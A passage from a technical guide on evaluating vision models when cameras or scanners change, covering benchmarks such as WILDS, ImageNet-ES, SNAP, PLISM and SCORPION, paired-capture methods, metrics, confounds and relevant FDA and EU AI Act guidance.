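These differences are large for the field. Under any one rule, none of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average, so a paper that tunes its own method on the test data and the older method elsewhere can report an improvement that comes only from the difference in tuning.

Koh and colleagues tuned their models on one set of unfamiliar cameras or hospitals and tested them on another. On their version of Camelyon17, a model tuned on the familiar hospitals scored 98.7% on those hospitals and 65.8% on the test hospital. When they tuned on a fourth hospital, which was in neither the training nor the test set, the model scored 93.2% on the familiar hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital. The 4.5-point gain on the test hospital is only suggestive, because results varied by five or six points across runs with different random starts.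 For the camera traps, the gain was about one point.

The score on the tuning hospital can't replace the score on the test hospital. It was 84.9%, almost 15 points higher than the test score. Koh and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the tuning itself, because they stopped each training run where the tuning hospital's score was highest.

A developer who has only five phones can't easily set aside two for tuning and testing, but can rotate them instead. Each phone is the test phone once, and each time the other four take turns as the tuning phone. Trying 20 versions of the training recipe this way takes 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 training runs, plus five final ones. The five resulting scores measure the training recipe rather than the model the developer will ship, because they come from five slightly different models and the shipped model will be trained on all five phones.

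### Hospitals, camera traps and scanners

These are the two datasets in *WILDS* that bear most directly on cameras:

| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find tumour in small patches of tissue | Name the animal species |
| Training | 302,436 patches from 3 hospitals | 129,809 photographs from 243 camera traps |
| Tuning | 34,904 patches from a 4th hospital | 14,961 photographs from 32 other traps |
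| Test | 85,054 patches from a 5th hospital | 42,791 photographs from 48 other traps |
| Score on familiar hospitals or traps | 93.2% accuracy | 47.0 macro F1 |
| Score on the test set | 70.3% accuracy | 31.0 macro F1 |

(F1 combines how many of a species' animals the model finds with how many of its identifications are right. Macro F1 averages this over the species, so that an ocelot counts as much as a cow.)

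The often-cited 23-point drop on Camelyon17 needs careful interpretation. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital as the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the result reflects a hard case rather than a typical hospital. The 93.2% comes from new patches on the same 30 slides the model trained on. The comparison therefore changes both the hospital and the slides, and some of the drop might also have occurred on new slides from a familiar hospital.

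They avoided this problem in another comparison by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and scoring the model on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Because the test images were the same in both cases, the lower score can't simply be due to their difficulty. The model must have lacked something that one slide from the hospital could supply. The comparison doesn't show whether this was related to the scanner, since the hospitals also differed in how they stained the tissue.

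The iWildCam figures are closer to an estimate for the typical case, because Koh and colleagues assigned the camera traps to the three sets at random. But a "camera" here is a fixed place with its own vegetation, light and animals, so the figures don't measure the effect of changing camera brands. The size of the drop also depends on the score used. Plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, because about a third of the pictures are empty and common species dominate the rest. Most of the decline was on rare species, which conservationists care about most.

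A further reason not to read these drops as typical is that Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the model did much worse on the unfamiliar part. For instance, they left out a dataset on recognising objects in street scenes from different places because they found no appreciable drop. *WILDS* shows that large drops occur in realistic settings, but it can't show how often they occur because its datasets were selected this way.

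*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 MIDOG challenge, which tested how well programs find dividing cells in images from different slide scanners. Pathologists count these cells to judge how aggressive a tumour is. Participants trained their programs on 200 cases from four scanners. The organisers then tested the programs on 100 further cases, also from four scanners, two of which were not in the training set. The winner reached an F1 of 0.748, better than six human experts. That figure averages over familiar and unfamiliar scanners, so by itself it doesn't show how much performance drops on a new scanner. The 2022 round was broader, with ten test domains that differed in tumour type, laboratory and scanner, and the best F1 was 0.764. Because all three varied, it was harder to attribute a failure to the scanner.

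Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021) describe the M&Ms challenge in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*. Fourteen teams entered programs that outlined the heart's chambers and muscle in magnetic resonance images. The 375 studies came from six hospitals, on scanners made by four manufacturers. For training, teams received 150 outlined studies from two manufacturers' scanners and 25 studies without outlines from a third's. The fourth manufacturer's scanners appeared only in the test. The test could therefore compare performance on scanners with outlined training images, scanners with only images that had no outlines, and scanners with no training images at all. Campello and colleagues concluded that handling new manufacturers' scanners needed more research.

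All of these scores date from 2022 or earlier, so they are history by now.

### Pathology foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models trained on slides from many places might no longer be affected by which scanner was used. Pathology is a good field in which to check this because several groups have trained foundation models there. These general-purpose models turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers, which others use to build programs for particular diagnoses.

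The hope hasn't come true so far. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on tissue from several scanners and found that the scanner still biased them. PathoROB, a benchmark with data from 34 medical centres, measures how much a model's embeddings reflect the tissue and how much they reflect the centre it came from. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), 20 foundation models tested on PathoROB remained sensitive to non-biological differences.

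The sensitivity seems treatable. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that extra training raised the average PathoROB robustness index of ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87, where higher is better. All ten models improved, with no loss on other tasks. All three papers propose their own remedies, which gives the researchers a reason to present the problem as serious and the remedies as good. Still, the papers report the same problem using different data.

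A single score can miss the effect of changing scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. The models' AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased sample higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, stayed largely stable. But their calibration, or how well a score of 0.8 matches an 80% chance of disease, shifted.

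Suppose a model scores tumours between 0.7 and 0.9 and healthy tissue between 0.1 and 0.4 on scanner 1, but every score is half as large on scanner 2. Tumours still score higher than healthy tissue, so the AUC is perfect on both scanners. But if the laboratory's software flags scores of 0.5 or higher, it will flag every tumour on scanner 1 and none on scanner 2. A tester who holds out a scanner should therefore evaluate the model at the threshold the product will use.

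In the same study, neither a model's size nor the amount of its training data reliably predicted how robust it was, so a laboratory still needs to test even the largest model.

### Photographs from real use

A test set can also come from the people who will use the system. Some blind people take photographs with their phones and send them to remote helpers, who tell them what the pictures show. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, used such photographs to build VizWiz-Classification, a test set for ImageNet classifiers. They began with 39,189 photographs and kept the 15,567 for which at least two of five captions mentioned a suitable object. Three crowdworkers then labelled each photograph. The final set has 8,900 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's categories.

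Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari ran 100 classifiers on the set. All of them were less accurate than on ImageNet, by 15.7 to 42.3 percentage points, and the best fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. Accuracy dropped this much even though, when a photograph showed several objects, they counted any of them as a right answer.

Of the 7,147 pictures with information about quality, 5,193 had at least one flaw, most often poor framing. These flaws explain only part of the drop in accuracy, because the classifiers still lost between 12.6 and 38.1 points on the pictures marked as clean. The best classifier got 59.7% of the clean pictures right and 51.8% of the flawed ones.

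VizWiz also offers a check on testing with artificially altered images. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with artificial blur, noise and other damage. Across 90 classifiers, a ten-point gain on ImageNet-C went with a gain of only about 5.6 points on the flawed VizWiz photographs. Models hardened with robustness methods, which were often built around such artificial damage, did no better on VizWiz than their ImageNet scores would predict. Models with more training data did about four points better than predicted.

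VizWiz-Classification can't isolate the effect of the camera, though. Its source data have captions and quality flags but no phone models, so the results can't be split by phone, and its photographers, homes and objects differ from ImageNet's along with the cameras. It measures how well a classifier handles the combination of all these differences in blind users' pictures. It may also be easier than real use, because it leaves out pictures too poor for two captioners to name the object. A company that collects pictures from its own users can easily build a better camera test by storing the phone model and settings with each picture.

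### When the model has seen the web

So far, the tester has known which cameras were in the training set, but testers usually don't know this for a model trained on web images. The web contains photographs from nearly every camera that sold in more than small numbers, and probably a few from the rest.

Cameras write metadata into their image files, which may include the make and model and three exposure settings (exposure time, f-number and ISO), but editing programs and websites often remove it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked 13 common vision datasets, which total 1.3 billion images. They could obtain only 980.1 million of these, because many of the datasets are just lists of web addresses and many of the links are dead. Of the images they obtained, 44.7 million, or under 5%, still had all three exposure settings.

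The share varies a great deal with where the images came from:

| Dataset | Images listed | Share with all three exposure settings |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC15M (from Flickr) | 15.4 million | 61.6% |
| COCO | 164,000 | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.6 million | 3.8% |
| COYO | 747 million | 2.1% |
| LAION400M | 413.6 million | 1.4% |
| Wukong | 101.4 million | 0.1% |

The largest datasets, which developers use for general-purpose models, are among the worst for missing metadata. Two other popular datasets could not be audited because all their metadata had been removed and no source was given for the images. Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted exposure settings, not camera models, so the share of files that include the camera model may be somewhat different. According to Brown and colleagues, the source cameras for ImageNet are usually unknown or at least unpublished.

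With so little metadata, a search of the training set can rarely show that a camera is new to a model. One tagged photograph from the test camera proves that it isn't new, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is. Suppose that a rare camera took 100 of the pictures in LAION400M, that 1.4% of files name their camera, and that these files are spread at random. The chance that none of the 100 has a tag is 0.986<sup>100</sup>, or about 24%. The tester also can't examine the images behind dead links, which the developer may have downloaded while the links still worked. For many commercial models, there is no public list of training images to search.

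A fairly safe choice is a camera released after the developer finished collecting the training images. Most of ImageNet's photographs are more than ten years old, so a phone released last year is certainly new to a model trained only on ImageNet. For a model trained on newer data, the tester needs to know when collection ended, including collection for any later updates. Even then, a new phone may have the same sensor as the previous year's phone.

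If the tester can't rule out that the model was trained on images from a camera, newly taken photographs from it can still support a narrower claim. The score shows how well the model handles new pictures from that camera, which is what a user who owns the same camera needs to know. It isn't evidence about cameras absent from the training data, so the report on the test shouldn't call the camera "unseen". A failure is still as informative as ever, because any earlier training on that camera should have helped the model.

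### What regulators ask

Medical device regulators have come closest to asking for held-out cameras. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a list of ten guiding principles. One principle is that training and test sets should be independent. Developers should consider every possible source of dependence between the two, including patients, data acquisition and site. The phone that photographed both the training and the test apples would be such a source.

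In January 2025, the FDA followed with more detailed draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent the intended patients and conditions of use, including the equipment that acquired the data, and examine performance in relevant subgroups as well as overall. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even in final form. Applicants should check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

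According to Koh and colleagues, the best practice among medical researchers is to test on images from a different hospital, or at least from a different scanner in the same hospital. They add that one extra hospital may not be enough, because their own fourth and fifth hospitals differed so much.

The European Union's AI Act covers more than medicine, and its wording is more general. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to take account of the particular setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible against errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The manufacturer must also state the accuracy in the instructions for use.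 Neither article mentions cameras, but Article 10 seems to imply that test data for a system that takes in photographs should include images from the cameras people use in that setting.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Neither the Act nor the FDA's draft specifies a number of cameras.

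## Photographing the same scenes under different settings

Paired capture records the same scene or specimen with several cameras or settings, so that only the capture differs. Without it, a tester who compares scores on photos from two camera traps, or on tissue scans from two hospitals, can't tell how much of the difference comes from the equipment and how much from the different animals or patients.

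Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 mugs in one phone's photographs and 70 of 100 in another's. If each phone photographed its own 100 mugs, the second hundred may simply have been harder. If both phones photographed the same mugs from the same spot in the same light, the mugs can't explain the gap. (With only 100 mugs, chance still might.)

### Running a sweep

The simplest kind of paired capture is a sweep, in which one camera photographs a scene again and again at different settings. Baek and colleagues did this with pictures on a screen, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos with real objects on a table. Between them, they show how to do each step:

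1. **Fix the scene.** Put the camera on a tripod and choose objects that keep still. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used only inanimate objects, so that exposures of up to 30 seconds wouldn't blur. (Their test therefore leaves out motion blur.)
2. **Fix the light.** Both teams blacked out the room. Kotseruba and Tsotsos lit the table with two LED panels and checked the brightness with a light meter.
3. **Fix every setting that isn't under test.** Kotseruba and Tsotsos kept the flash off and the lens at 35 mm, and set the white balance by hand once for each light level. Automatic white balance could have changed the colours from one shot to the next.
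4. **Sweep the settings that are.** A computer should operate the camera, because a hand on the shutter button can move it. Baek and colleagues paused for one second after each change of setting, seven after a change of light and ten after a change of picture.
5. **Log every photograph.** The file's metadata usually include the exposure settings but not which lamps were on.
6. **Crop identically.** Baek and colleagues photographed a distinctive reference picture, measured its position and size in the frame, and calculated the crop for all other pictures from that. If the tester cropped each shot by eye, the framing could vary along with the settings.
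7. **Check the images by eye.** Baek and colleagues put all the versions of a picture side by side with the original, and three people looked them over.

The tester also needs a rule for discarding unusable images. Kotseruba and Tsotsos discarded photographs with more than 95% pure black or pure white pixels. Such a rule should depend only on the pixels, because a rule that uses the model's answers may remove images the model fails on.

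### ImageNet-ES

Baek and colleagues called their dataset ImageNet-ES, for "environment and sensor". They took 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 categories, displayed them one at a time on a large screen, and photographed the screen. (Photographing a displayed or printed picture instead of the object itself is called recapture.) Half of the pictures went into a validation part and half into a test part, with different camera settings for each:

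| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Room lights | On, off | On, off |
| Manual settings | 64 (four values each of ISO, exposure time and aperture) | 27 (three values of each) |
| Auto exposure | 5 shots | 5 shots |
| Photographs | 138,000 | 64,000 |

That makes 202,000 photographs. They took five shots on auto exposure because the camera may choose differently each time.

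The test settings span 6 stops of ISO (250 to 16000), 8 stops of shutter speed (1/1000 s to 1/4 s), and a little over 3 stops of aperture (f/16 to f/5). The brightest combination therefore produces an image signal more than 100,000 times as strong as the darkest, and many of the combinations in between are ones no photographer would choose for photographing a screen.

Baek and colleagues ran eleven classifiers on the test part. These five show the pattern, with accuracy in percent:

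| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Auto exposure | All 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

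EfficientNet-B0 with a good camera setting did better than OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has more than 100 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues conclude that research may have put too much emphasis on improving models and too little on taking suitable pictures. The results in the last column are somewhat better than a user could expect, because they chose the best setting by its accuracy on the test pictures, while a user would have to choose it in advance.

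With auto exposure, eight of the eleven models were less accurate than their average across the manual settings, even though some of those settings were nearly useless. Baek and colleagues attribute this to auto exposure being designed to produce photographs that look good to people. They also show examples in which a model did well on photographs so pale that a person would struggle to recognise the object.

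Turning the room lights on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with auto exposure, and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. A setting that works well under one kind of lighting may therefore work badly under another.

### Training on captured images

Baek and colleagues also used the validation photographs to compare captured training images with software alterations. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a ResNet-50 with several recipes and tested the results on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, the collection of pictures with artificial damage:

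| Fine-tuning recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with extensive software alterations | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| The same, with captured images for half the training set | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

The software alterations raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the artificially damaged pictures but did not improve accuracy on the captured ones. A developer who had tested only on the artificially damaged pictures would have chosen the second recipe and wrongly expected it to help with a real camera.

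Some of the 6.2-point gain from training on captured images may come from adapting to the screen used in the experiment. The training photographs showed different pictures at different settings from the test photographs, but both sets were taken with the same camera, screen and room. Testing with a second camera would have shown how much of the gain carries over.

Another result in the same paper is more favorable to software alterations. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with the two strongest alteration methods from the table classified 61.4% of the manual photographs correctly, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary version. However, Baek and colleagues also list a larger training set for this model, so the alterations may not explain the improvement.

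### ImageNet-ES-Diverse

Unlike most objects, a screen gives off its own light. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing images on a screen may not capture how light interacts with real three-dimensional objects, and suggest using printed photographs or real objects instead.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, followed the first suggestion to test a program that picks camera settings to suit the vision model. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC, which resists glare, humidity and creases, and fixed each sheet to a magnetic board 28 cm from the camera. They used a sheet with guide lines to help align the camera. The camera model, the 27 manual settings and the five automatic shots were the same as before.

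The photographs for ImageNet-ES-Diverse were taken under six lighting conditions, produced by varying the brightness of two lamps separately. Complete darkness was left out because a print would come out black. Five people checked the resulting 192,000 photographs. The dataset has only a test set.

Printing the pictures made a great difference. Here is the average accuracy of twelve models, in percent:

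| | Auto exposure | All 27 manual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on a screen | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Printed pictures | 34.2 | 21.4 |

The models averaged 90.7% on the original files. Auto exposure was clearly better than the average manual setting on prints but worse on the screen, so it is not always worse than a random setting.

The likely reason is that a print needs more light than a glowing screen, so more of the 27 settings leave it too dark. If so, the average over all settings depends heavily on which settings the tester included. Adding ten more dark settings would have lowered the average for the same model and camera.

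### SNAP

Kotseruba and Tsotsos avoided recapture by photographing real objects. Their dataset, SNAP, is named after shutter speed, ISO sensitivity and aperture. It has 100 scenes, ten for each of ten categories: backpacks, ties, water bottles, cups, laptops, computer mice, remote controls, keyboards, mobile phones and comic books. Each scene contains two to five objects of one category on a plain grey cloth. They used two light levels, 1,000 lux (like an overcast day) and 10 lux (like twilight).

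For each scene and light level, they took one automatic photograph and then varied the settings across 18 exposure times, seven ISO values and five apertures. That makes 630 combinations per scene and light level, or 126,000 in total. The published dataset has 37,558 images, so it includes fewer than a third of the combinations. Presumably most of the others came out nearly black or nearly white.

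To compare photographs with different settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos calculated an exposure value (EV) from the f-number *N*, the exposure time *t* in seconds and the ISO *S*:

$$\mathrm{EV} = \log_2 \frac{N^2}{t} - \log_2 \frac{S}{100}.$$

Exposure value (EV) is the inverse of the earlier brightness formula, measured in stops, so raising it by one halves the brightness. The best exposure was at about EV 11 in the bright light and EV 5 in the dim light, or about 1/30 s and 2 s at f/8 and ISO 100. The researchers could then label each photograph with its EV offset, which is its distance from the best exposure for its light level.

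They tested 52 models: 23 classifiers, 16 object detectors (which draw boxes around objects), and 13 vision-language models (which give written answers to questions about a picture).

**Classification.** The classifiers did best within two stops of the ideal exposure, and they found underexposed photographs harder than overexposed ones. Larger models trained on more data were more robust to poor exposure. One of them, a ConvNeXt-XXL trained on captioned web images, classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly even when they were nearly black (five stops too dark) or nearly white (eight stops too bright).

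Only two classifiers matched their ImageNet accuracy on SNAP as a whole, and the rest fell short by 10 to 50%. Camera settings explain only part of this gap. Many models trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of SNAP's mobile phones, often mistaking modern phones for iPods, because ImageNet's phones are mostly flip phones and keyboard phones. Comparing accuracy on SNAP and ImageNet therefore mixes the effects of new objects and new settings. Comparing exposures of the same phone within SNAP avoids this problem.

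**Detection.** Exposure affected the detectors even more than the classifiers, and their errors already increased within the two-stop range. Unlike the classifiers, they did worse on overly bright photographs than on dark ones. They usually put their boxes in the right place, and most of the error came from missed or misclassified objects. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that this weakness comes from ImageNet, which developers usually use to train the first stage of a detector.

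In the question-answering test, the vision-language models had to name and count the objects, both in free text and by choosing from a list. For comparison, 43 people answered the same questions about 8,600 of the photographs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed them each photograph for only a fifth of a second, to limit how much the brain could reprocess it.

Over all exposures, people were right 66% of the time, and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right 77% of the time. But at their best exposure, people reached 89%, while the three leading models peaked between 77% and 80%. Photographs more than three stops too dark lowered people's average, because people could only guess at them. On overly bright photographs, people still did better than nearly all the models. The models date from around 2024, and current ones may well do better.

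Whether people or models score higher therefore depends on how many dark photographs are in the test. A sweep contains each setting about equally often, whereas users see far more well-exposed pictures. Suppose a model is right on 90% of well-exposed pictures and 40% of badly exposed ones. On a sweep with equal numbers of both, it scores 65%. For a user whose camera exposes 95% of pictures well, its expected accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. If testers report accuracy separately for each exposure, readers can calculate the expected accuracy for their own mix of pictures.

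Kotseruba and Tsotsos name several limits of their study. They used one camera model, a Canon DSLR, so they couldn't test the effect of different sensors. Its lens didn't cover all the apertures found in the common datasets, and the widest they used was f/5.6. They changed settings in full stops, while most cameras offer half or third stops, and used only two light levels, because anything finer would have taken hours per scene.

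### What SNAP's sensitivity index counts

The inconsistency figures for SNAP come from a sensitivity index, which is based on groups of near-identical photographs (the same scene at the same EV offset). The index is the percentage of groups in which the model's scores have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) greater than 1.

For a classifier, each score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *p* is the share of right answers in a group, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio is

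$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when *p* is less than one half. If *p* is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the group has no ratio to count. The index therefore picks out groups in which the model is right on fewer than half of the photographs but not on none. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with *n* − 1 instead of *n*. A model that is right on exactly 5 of 10 photographs then has a ratio of 1.05, and the group counts too.)

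Here are three imaginary classifiers, each tested on ten groups of ten photographs:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Sensitivity index | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 in every group | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 of 10 in nine groups, 4 of 10 in one | 94% | 10% | 10% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first classifier's answers vary on every scene, yet its index is perfect, while the second classifier is far better but has a worse index. A low index therefore doesn't prove stability, though a high one does prove instability, because every group it counts contains both right and wrong answers. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report an index of nearly 10% for the five best classifiers, so the share of groups with mixed answers must be at least that high, and it may be much higher.

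The index has almost the opposite meaning for the detectors, because their scores measure error. If an error score is either 0 or 1, a ratio above 1 means that the detector fails on some of the near-identical photographs but fewer than half. Real detection scores can also fall between 0 and 1, so this interpretation is only approximate. The index reached nearly 20% for some detectors' missed or misnamed objects and over 20% for some classifiers, but it counts different kinds of group in the two cases, so these figures aren't comparable. The share of groups with mixed answers, as in the last column, would avoid this problem for any task in which an answer is either right or wrong.

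### Pairs from phones and older cameras

To find out how replacing the camera affects a model, the tester has to photograph the same scene with a second camera, because varying the settings on one camera can't show this.

*PairCams*, a dataset from *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, consists of 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene. One photograph in each pair comes from a smartphone released in 2018 or later, and the other from a digital camera released in 2014 or earlier. The photographers used 16 devices, kept the same angle, turned off the flash, and left exposure and white balance on automatic. Judging by the number of images per device, the older devices must have included a 2013 Motorola phone, so the two groups aren't strictly phones and cameras.

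The search test mentioned earlier uses these pairs. Given one device's photograph of an object, an image encoder has to find the other device's photograph of the same object. The researchers ran each search twice, with the same query and right answer but different wrong options. When the query was a phone's photograph, the wrong options came from older cameras in one run and from phones in the other. Any change in the result must therefore come from the wrong options.

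Suppose the search starts from a phone photograph of a mug, and the encoder gives an older camera's photograph of the same mug a similarity of 0.80. A photograph of a different mug might score 0.75 if an older camera took it but 0.83 if a phone did, because phone photographs resemble one another. The search would then return the wrong mug only when the photograph of the different mug came from a phone.

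All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong options came from the same type of device as the query. One encoder's search success rate fell from nearly perfect in the easier condition to below 85%. The effect was largest for encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP. The researchers suspect this is because developers rarely alter the colours of the training images for such models. When they trained a model of this type with random colour changes, it kept fewer traces of the camera, though the improvement was uneven.

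They also tried to study cameras without pairs, using 356,459 photographs from Flickr. In such photographs, the subject can hint at the camera, since people who photograph birds tend to use long lenses. The researchers covered 95% of each photograph to suppress these clues, a step that pairs made unnecessary. A simple classifier could still often guess the manufacturer from an encoder's output. Its accuracy exceeded 20% for all the encoders trained on captioned pictures and 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance among nine manufacturers. However, some clues may have remained, and results from covered photographs are weak evidence of how the camera affects ordinary use.

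### Rescanned tissue slides

Glass slides suit paired capture because the tissue stays in place for years and the slides fit any scanner. The organisers of the MIDOG challenge scanned each slide twice, once on its assigned scanner and once on the hospital's routine scanner. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* explains that the second scan was made to let a pathologist select the area to examine without being influenced by the assigned scanner. But *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the challenge data don't include pairs that others could use to compare scanners.

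Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, published a much larger collection called PLISM. They stained slides of 46 human tissue types in 13 ways and photographed them with 13 devices: seven slide scanners and six smartphones attached to a microscope. Software aligned the images by matching landmarks in the tissue. One part has 310,947 images, showing 3,417 places on the slides in all 91 combinations of scanner and stain. The other has 57,902 images, showing 4,454 places, each recorded by all 13 devices under a single stain.

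Only some of these comparisons are truly paired. Pathologists can't stain the same slice of tissue 13 times, so Ochi and colleagues used neighbouring slices from the same block. Matching points on these slices were typically 43 micrometres apart, more than a third of the width of an image in the scanner collection, so images of two stains may show different cells. For scanner and phone images of the same slice, this error was only 1 micrometre, much less than the width of a cell. A tester comparing devices should therefore use images of a single stain.

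The iPhones ran one app with automatic exposure, and the Android phones ran another with fixed exposure. The iPhone 6 saved compressed JPEGs, while the other phones used formats that can preserve full detail. Although the tissue was identical, any difference between iPhones and Android phones could come from the app settings rather than the cameras.

*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* reuses the scanner images but leaves out two stains, for which the tissue had spent about 24 hours in the dye. The resulting colours were real but more intense than would be realistic in a hospital. The remaining 263,109 images still include all seven scanners.

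Ryu and colleagues' SCORPION dataset is smaller but simpler. They scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out ten areas per slide, which gives 480 areas and 2,400 images. All five images of an area show the same slice with the same stain.

In their first analysis, they measured the average and spread of the red, green and blue values in each image. When they plotted all the images together, the values from the five scanners overlapped so much that the scanners appeared nearly alike. After they subtracted the values of one reference scanner, area by area, most of the scanners separated clearly. Pairing can reveal a consistent difference between scanners even when it is small compared with the variation between areas. For example, suppose three areas have a brightness of 100, 150 and 200 on one scanner and 110, 160 and 210 on another. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, but every area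 is 10 units brighter on the second scanner.

Ryu and colleagues then tested a model that divides tissue into cancer, the connective tissue around it, and background. For each pair of scanners, they compared the model's two maps of the same area using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by their combined size. Identical maps score 100. Across the ten pairs, the ordinary model averaged 84.9, and its worst pair scored 75.6. The best version trained to give consistent answers on recoloured images averaged 90.3 and scored 85.4 on the worst pair.

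They report the worst pair because a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on which of two scanners the hospital owns, and an average could hide one bad pair among nine good ones. The average also mixes familiar and unfamiliar scanners. The training images came from two of the five scanners, so one of the ten pairs has only familiar scanners, six have one of each, and three have only unfamiliar ones.

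These scores are computed without a pathologist's map, so they measure agreement but not correctness. A model that labels everything as background would score 100 on every pair. When Ryu and colleagues increased the reward for consistency beyond a certain point, agreement between scanners kept rising while accuracy on separate, labelled test images fell. They attribute this to the model giving trivial answers. A tester should therefore always report accuracy alongside agreement.

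### One camera's settings or several cameras

A sweep can show which setting lowers accuracy and the value at which the drop begins. If accuracy stays steady up to ISO 3200 and then drops, the developer can tell users not to exceed that value or add noisier images to the training set. But the result applies only to the sensor and image signal processor tested. Another camera may produce as much noise at ISO 800 as this one does at 3200, or may remove noise differently.

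Pairs from different devices show the combined effect of changing the lens, sensor, ISP and automatic functions. This is what a hospital wants to know before buying a new scanner. But if the model fails, the pairs don't show which part of the device is responsible, so the developer may not know what to fix.

A tester can get some of both by running the same few settings on each device. In the turbidity experiment, the Huawei differed from the Samsung both as a phone and in being on automatic exposure. The tester could photograph the same cloudy milk samples with each phone, first on manual and then on automatic. The Huawei's smaller aperture lets in about half as much light, so on manual it would need about 1/30 s to match the Samsung's 1/60 s. Suppose the average errors, in NTU, came out like this:

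| | Manual exposure | Automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Huawei | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Switching to automatic exposure adds 1.8 or 1.9 NTU of error, depending on the phone, while changing the phone adds only 0.4 or 0.5. The developer could therefore fix most of the problem by having the app lock the exposure. If instead the error had been high only for the Huawei on automatic, neither the phone nor the exposure mode alone would explain it, and the developer would have to look at how that phone chooses its exposure. Varying the exposure settings on the Samsung alone would have missed this, and a single set of Huawei photographs would have shown the error but not its cause.

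## Checking that the camera, not the test set-up, caused the drop

Suppose a model is right on 90% of its old test photographs, taken with an old phone, and on 79% of new ones taken with a new phone. Before blaming the new phone, the tester can photograph the new scenes with the old phone as well. If the model is right on 82% of those, eight of the eleven points came with the new scenes, their labels or their framing, and only three came with the phone. Anything that changes along with the camera and could explain the drop in its place is a confound. These are the usual ones:

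| Confound | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients or places | The old camera also does worse on the new patients or places | Record the same subjects with both cameras |
| Class mix | Overall accuracy falls, but accuracy within each class doesn't | Compare class by class, or weight both sets to the same mix |
| Labelling rules | A second annotator accepts many of the "wrong" answers | One team labels both sets under one set of rules, without knowing the camera |
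| Object size in the frame | Accuracy follows the object's width in pixels, even within one camera | Frame the object equally large with each camera |
| Print quality | Accuracy stays below that on the original files at every exposure | Use the same prints for every camera, and check some results on real objects |
| Area used for light metering | The object is too dark or too bright on auto exposure but fine on a fixed setting | Meter on the object, or set the exposure by hand |
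| Cropping | Accuracy changes when someone crops the same files differently | Fix one cropping rule and keep the uncropped files |

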